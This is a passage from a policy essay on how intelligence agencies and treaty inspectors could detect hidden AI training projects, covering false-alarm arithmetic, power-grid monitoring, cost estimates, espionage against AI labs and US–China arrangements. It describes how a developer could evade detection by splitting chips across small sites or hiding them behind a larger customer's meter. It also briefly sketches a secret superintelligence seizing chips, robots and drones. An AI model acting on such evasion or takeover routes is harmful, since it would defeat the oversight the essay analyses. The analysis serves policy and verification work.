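An agency that finds nothing for ten years therefore can't assume there is nothing to find. A new search method would help more than further years of the old one, because it might catch projects that the old one always misses. Events such as a change of government or a dispute among the staff could also expose a project that had stayed hidden for years.

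### Clearing false alarms takes time

In a second illustration, an agency screens 100,000 groups, 10 of which are dangerous. Its test flags 90 per cent of dangerous groups and 1 per cent of harmless ones. The agency misses one dangerous group and gets 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

If a team needs two weeks to clear each alert and the agency has 50 teams, clearing them all would take about 40 weeks. If every flagged project were six months from success, the agency would reach about six of the nine dangerous groups in time. A second test with the same error rates, used only on the flagged groups, would cut the list to 8 dangerous groups and 10 harmless ones, which the teams could clear in two weeks. But this works only if the second test uses different evidence, because two tests based on unusual chip purchases would flag many of the same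 innocent buyers.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines a real version of this problem in American electricity use. It considers a developer who splits a training run over many small sites, some with only 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes.

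About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Most businesses close at night, so their average use is about half their peak, but a site that trains AI around the clock stays close to its peak. Among measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 6 of 796 stayed that close to their peak. If the same share of all 943,000 did, inspectors would have about 7,100 buildings to visit. The real number may be far smaller, because almost no buildings in a nationally representative model had this pattern.

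BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, has done something similar. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites, each probably using about as much power as 16 H100s. BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. This shows that utilities can find such sites, although thousands were already running by then.

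#### Hiding behind a larger customer

A careful developer would put the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes the business must use at least five times as much power as the chips, so that the extra use does not stand out. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts. In many of the paper's scenarios, they would need roughly 30,000 visits to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make in a year.

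Random inspections are more likely to catch a network that has more sites. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of the possible hosts and the network has k sites, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a network of 10 sites, they would have to visit 26 per cent of the hosts. If the network had 20,000 chips spread over 1,250 sites, visiting 0.24 per cent would be enough. If the developer put all 20,000 in one place, inspectors could list the possible hosts, because only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that many chips.

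These results depend on access to electricity data and the right to enter buildings, so they help a government at home or inspectors under a treaty much more than a foreign spy. Parshall also leaves out projects that generate their own power.

### From a clue to a decision

Parshall aims for discovery within about two years. A developer should not start a training run so long that somebody who began later, with better hardware and methods, would finish first. If the yearly growth rates of hardware value, algorithmic efficiency and spending are g_H, g_S and g_I, expressed as natural logarithms, the longest sensible run is

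T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Under a halt like MIRI's, with growth of 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, the deadline for discovery, T, is about two years. Hardware value now grows 37 per cent a year, and algorithmic efficiency triples annually. These two rates alone reduce T to less than nine months, so faster progress leaves less time for discovery.

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows tenfold in a year. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and counts the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The table applies this growth rate to the operations and assessments described earlier.

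| Work | Time taken | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, with inside access | 11 weeks | 1.6-fold |
| Al Kibar, from photographs of the reactor to the Israeli attack | About 5 months | 2.6-fold |
| Al Kibar, from reports of a joint project to those photographs | About 2 years | 100-fold |
| Natanz, from the request for access to the sabotage | About 3 years | 1,000-fold |

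An agency that needed two years to get a source inside a frontier project would be working from a badly outdated idea of what it was looking for. However, METR's rate of improvement comes from developers who keep adding chips. A hidden project with a fixed number of chips would improve more slowly, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. Two years could be quick enough under a treaty but much too slow in a race.

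Governments would also have to agree that the danger was real. AI has no equivalent of a visible missile launch, as Wildeford and Delaney noted, so the warning would probably be a judgement by experts who often disagree. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A contains no procedure for settling such disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, the two countries' regulators disagree about the danger, and their presidents threaten and shout at each other before agreeing to ban it. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

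Governments could save time by preparing before they find a hidden project. MIRI discusses a closely supervised "shadow" project, limited to as many chips as a hidden project might have, which would help officials judge what the hidden project had probably achieved. The MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about the idea, because the shadow project could become dangerous while trying to match a hidden project that does not exist.

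### Days, months or years

How quickly AI could improve itself matters most for a project with many chips. One reader recalled that in *AI 2027*, an AI system does about ten years' work on its successor in two months. Another reader of Plan A thought that millions of AI systems at the level of top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, regardless of the rules. In Bostrom's fast scenario, the last stage takes days or less.

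People who expect a slower pace point out that AI researchers would have to wait for experiments however fast they think. Suppose the remaining research would take people ten years, and AI does everything except wait for experiments 100 times as fast. If 30 per cent of the ten years is waiting, the work takes about three years. If 3 per cent is waiting, it takes about five months, and with 0.1 per cent it takes 40 days. Finishing in days would require both almost no waiting and a far greater gain in speed.

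The figures from Anthropic described earlier fit the slower view for now. If its staff work 12 times faster but its models improve only twice as fast, and the difference is due to work that AI did not speed up, that work made up about 45 per cent of the original time. Even if staff could do everything else instantly, progress would be only 2.2 times as fast as before. This limit may not last, because better AI could also choose more useful experiments or learn more from small ones. IFP, an American think tank, expects that even deliberately paced automated research could bring much faster improvement than today's.

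For a leading developer, months to a few years seems the most reasonable estimate. Days are possible, but only if AI needs hardly any new experiments. Over months or years, an agency could hope to notice a change if it already had good sources inside the company.

Plan A would give governments more warning of hidden projects, but leave everybody with less warning if the deal failed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the huge stock of chips built during the pause would greatly speed up an intelligence explosion once governments stopped restraining their use. Plan A would address this by putting America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that each side could destroy its own before the other seized them. Discovering a hidden project could well break the deal, and governments would then have to destroy the data centres while deciding how to stop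 the project.

There might still be time to respond after a hidden project had succeeded. One critic argued that a superintelligence would probably need to build robots, factories and weapons before it could overpower other countries, and that those countries would notice the buildup and bomb it. The critic also thought Plan A weakens this safeguard, because a secret superintelligence could try to seize the chips, robots and drones the world had already built.

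## What agencies do now and what a worldwide search would need

Bostrom thought in 2014 that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for AGI research. American agencies now have written orders to study foreign AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, tells the director of national intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The order covers chips, data centres, models and their uses, and other governments' AI policies. The State Department is to work out how to share the findings with allies. According to the think tank IAPS, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) had already recommended monitoring foreign frontier projects that might affect national security.

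The memorandum's public text doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or undeclared laboratories. It provides for a classified annex, so agencies may have secret orders to search for hidden projects. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution by an administration that had left developers fairly free.

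The other main public document is the annual threat assessment. In the March 2026 edition, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) calls early warning of changes in rivals' intentions and abilities a critical part of its work. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the assessment gives AI far more space than in 2024 or 2025 and calls China the "most capable competitor". But the assessment mostly treats AI as something that worsens existing threats, such as those from China, Russia and terrorist groups. An agency that thinks of AI this way will watch what armies and hackers do with it, and may pay less attention to who is building the next model.

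### What anonymous officials say

Press reports describe much more activity, but they rely on anonymous sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration then asked them to pause that work. It adds that the NSA examines unreleased American models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows one down.

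Two days later, on 8 December, the NSA said it "is not slowing down advances in technology". *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency as saying it works with the laboratories against foreign services that target "their models, research, and people". *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026) presents the statement as a rebuttal. However, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the NSA didn't say whether it had asked for a pause. The agency could have asked for one and still believe that it wasn't slowing the technology down.

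If the anonymous account is right, the NSA knows what the best American models can do before the public does, so it can compare foreign models with them. But it learned this by asking companies that wanted to cooperate, which is little evidence of how much it can learn about Chinese laboratories. According to a *Washington Post* report, also of 8 December, the CIA has begun briefing American AI companies on Chinese work. This is better evidence of what American agencies can find out about China, because the CIA presumably has some information that the companies don't.

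Agencies are also short of computing power. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns*, an AI-generated summary of press reports, describes a secret $9 billion package to buy chips and infrastructure for agencies such as the NSA and CIA. At the earlier figure of about $45,000 per H100, that would buy around 200,000 of them. The summary gives no figure for the share that would go to monitoring foreign AI, and agencies have many other uses for the chips.

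In October, President Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, which sounds more like policy work than espionage.

Much less is public about other countries. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said the agency was studying possible future risks from AI systems that escape human control. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but it is part of a science ministry and depends on developers' consent. China's intelligence services say almost nothing about their work, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the victims of their spying.

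### American laboratories as targets

A foreign service that spies on American AI companies does the same job that American agencies do in China. It already knows who the leaders are and where they work, so it can concentrate on tracking their progress and copying what it can.

Tromblay (2025) describes a Chinese system that combines hackers, company insiders and front companies, and considers insiders the most damaging. The best-documented case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. American prosecutors said he began copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and computing clusters in May 2022, while preparing to work for Chinese companies. Google didn't notice until late 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google could legally monitor its own network and still took about a year and a half to find him, so a careful source working for a foreign agency could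 probably go undetected for at least as long.

Companies now take the threat more seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* article about their defences. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put up "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices, and a bug has turned up in one of its meeting rooms. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where it works on superintelligence. Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch its own employees. It also told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so.

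Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that government protection hadn't kept up. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, as saying that work against foreign spies had "lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism had taken the resources after 2001. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, thought AI itself could help to detect human spies. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith argues that most sensitive technology was in government laboratories and a limited group of defence contractors during the Cold War, but much of it is now in private companies that weren't built to keep secrets from a state.

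The June memorandum offers companies help with threat intelligence, data-centre security and staff vetting, but only if they are "willing". China's 2017 intelligence law, by contrast, requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Chinese authorities also reportedly told leading AI researchers in early 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States, where American officers might approach them. American agencies therefore face a harder target than Chinese agencies do, as Arnold suspected.

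Vetting also has drawbacks. Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that some witnesses at another House hearing in June cautioned against broad measures aimed at China. American laboratories employ many Chinese-born researchers, and the China Initiative gave those researchers good reason to worry about such measures.

### What each aim would cost

Congress appropriated about $106 billion for American intelligence in the 2024 financial year. A secret budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed $52.6 billion in funding and about 107,000 staff. That is about $490,000 per employee, including the cost of satellites and computers, or about $700,000 in today's money.

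The next table uses this figure to estimate the cost of the three aims. All its staff numbers and costs are rough estimates for illustration, and no agency has published anything similar. Each column includes the work in the one before it.

| | Following the leader | Following every serious project | Finding every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to watch | 10 known developers | 100 projects, plus a search for undeclared ones | 47 million software developers |
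| Analysts with AI expertise | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Other staff | 200 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| Recruited agents | 10 to 30 | Several hundred | Informers in every country |
| Sensors | Pictures of known sites | Two surveys a year of half the world's land | The same, plus electricity meters |
| Computing | 2,000 H100s | 5,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| Allied access | A few close allies | Chip, customs and bank records from dozens of countries | Police and communications data from every country |
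| Legal powers | Existing foreign-intelligence law | Compulsory reporting of chips and large purchases | Power to read anyone's messages and enter any building |
| Yearly cost | $0.2 billion | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| Share of US intelligence budget | 0.2% | 5% | 11% |

The United States could easily afford to monitor the leading developer, and probably does so already. Inside access would lower the cost further. METR's assessment of Anthropic needed about two and a half full-time staff, so about 25 people could review ten developers almost continuously if all ten gave them access. The table shows a larger staff mostly because agencies would be working without permission.

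Finding enough experts to follow every serious project would be harder than finding the money. The two land surveys cost about $2 billion at the commercial price of $15 per square kilometre, and agencies with their own satellites might pay less. But a thousand analysts who understand frontier AI would equal a fifth of the estimated technical staff of the leading companies, where good researchers can earn far more than in government. The June memorandum calls for a reserve of outside AI experts for agencies to consult, and for courses on frontier AI for existing staff. Both would help, though experts who still work for a developer would have a conflict of interest when judging its rivals.

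Records from other countries would be harder to get. An agency can photograph a building in Malaysia without the government's permission, but it needs help from Malaysian customs officers or a spy to learn what went into it. Smaller allies may also hesitate to share their companies' purchase records if the United States could use them to help its own firms.

#### Why the third figure is misleading

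The estimated cost of finding every group is only $12 billion because software would do most of the reading. Suppose each of the 47 million developers writes 20,000 tokens of messages and code a day. A model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations to read one. An H100 chip running at a fifth of its top speed could then read about 2,700 tokens a second, so around 4,000 of them, costing $180 million, could read everything.

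People would still have to check the alerts. If the software wrongly flagged one developer in 1,000 each year, there would be 47,000 alerts. If a team of five took two weeks to check each one, the agency would need about 2,000 teams, or 10,000 people. This work accounts for most of the difference between the second and third columns. If the software wrongly flagged one in 100 instead, the agency would need about 100,000 people, at a cost of $70 billion. Without software, it would need 940,000 analysts, who would cost around $660 billion a year, six times the American intelligence budget.

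A cheaper search would still miss isolated groups and newcomers who aren't professional developers. An agency also couldn't easily narrow the search to people who have capable models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

No existing law would allow such a search. The most useful American power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA obtain foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each person. Officers may not use it to target Americans, although it also picks up Americans' messages to foreigners. Legis1 reported in June 2026 that the power was about to expire, and that one witness told Congress the law wasn't written to protect Americans from surveillance strengthened by AI. British agencies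 can intercept foreign communications in bulk, but a minister and a judge must approve the warrant. Neither American nor British law gives officers the right to enter a laboratory in China.

### Bostrom's price for watching everyone

Bostrom considered the most extreme version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked what a civilisation would have to do if it discovered a technology that let almost any small group cause mass destruction. Ordinary policing would be too slow, since one successful attack would be a catastrophe. He described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police.

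He calculated that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, ten times what the United States spends on intelligence.

Suppose the software examines one picture a second from each tag for 16 hours a day, and each picture takes as much work as 250 tokens of text. With the same model as before, 8 billion tags would require about 500 million H100s, many times the number in existence. The chips would cost about $560 per person per year if they lasted five years, and they would use roughly a fifth of the world's electricity. Examining one picture a minute would require only 8 million H100s. A smaller specialised model would reduce the cost further, and chips keep improving, so cost alone probably won't rule out the scheme for long.

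A much better objection than cost is that whoever ran the system could use it to make a dictatorship permanent. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, and accepts that building such a system is risky even if its builders never mean to switch it on. He doesn't recommend it for the world as it is, but argues that universal surveillance might be the lesser evil if the alternative were near-certain destruction. Only people who think that AGI is that dangerous, and that a few chips will soon be enough to build it, have reason to take the argument seriously.

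The scheme may also work badly against AI research. A tag can recognise someone mixing chemicals fairly easily, but an engineer training a dangerous model looks like any other engineer at a screen. If the software raised one false alarm per wearer every ten years, officers would face about 2 million a day. A government with a secret project could exempt its own scientists, since it would presumably control the tags in its territory. AI systems that do research wouldn't wear tags, so inspectors would have to monitor the computers anyway.

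Far milder measures already meet resistance. The June memorandum mainly concerns how agencies buy and use AI, but the privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it pays only "lip service" to civil liberties.

### When a warning helps one side to compete

The CIA briefings pose a different problem, one that would exist even if agencies followed only the leader. The briefings are meant to help American firms keep their lead over China, according to the *Washington Post*, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). The newspaper adds that they appear to break with a long-standing policy against giving private companies foreign trade secrets that would help them compete. President Obama put that policy in a directive in 2014, and a 2022 executive order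 repeated it.

The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China's AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026) reports that the CIA has set up a new unit to share this intelligence. The companies reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but the *Post* couldn't confirm which ones take part or how much they learn, and the CIA declined to comment. The briefings might therefore contain technical methods, or only general judgements about how advanced Chinese developers are.

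There is a good case for some sharing. Companies need to know which foreign services are attacking them and how, and the House Homeland Security Committee recommends more such exchange. Engineers at leading laboratories can also tell analysts whether a Chinese result is important, and that advice might have reduced the surprise over DeepSeek. Officials quoted by the *Post* defend the briefings as a response to China, which they say has passed stolen American secrets to its own companies.

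Passing on Chinese methods would be much harder to reconcile with monitoring for safety. If Beijing believes that whatever the CIA learns will reach OpenAI, it has a commercial reason as well as a military one to shut the CIA out, and Chinese developers will hide harmless work along with dangerous work. The CIA would also lose some possible sources. A Chinese scientist who is frightened of superintelligence might talk to a foreign government to slow the race, but would have little reason to help an American company win it. And as more people at the companies hear a secret, a Chinese intelligence service can more easily learn that it has leaked and look for the source.

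A company that hears its Chinese rival is close behind may skip some safety tests, even if it learns none of the rival's methods. An agency whose purpose is to preserve a lead also has a motive to stress the more alarming evidence.

Separating the two kinds of information would be a partial remedy. A warning unit could tell companies about attacks on their own systems, and tell only the government about a rival's abilities and methods. Officials could then ask company experts narrow technical questions without saying where the material came from. China would still have to take the arrangement on trust. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, and American officials later accused China of breaking the promise.

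### What the dialogue with China allows

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included it.

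The two governments have left monitoring almost entirely to their intelligence services, because talks and an incident channel don't entitle either government to count the other's chips, visit its data centres or interview its researchers. These arrangements also don't prohibit spying, and they don't protect satellites and other sensors from interference, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did.

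The channel could still help clear up a false alarm. If American analysts noticed a large unexplained cluster in western China, officials could ask about it before anyone proposed sabotage. They would need a way to check the answer, and asking might require the analysts to reveal how they found the cluster. A single agreed visit to a disputed site would give them better evidence than an assurance, and would show whether either government would allow such a visit before a crisis.
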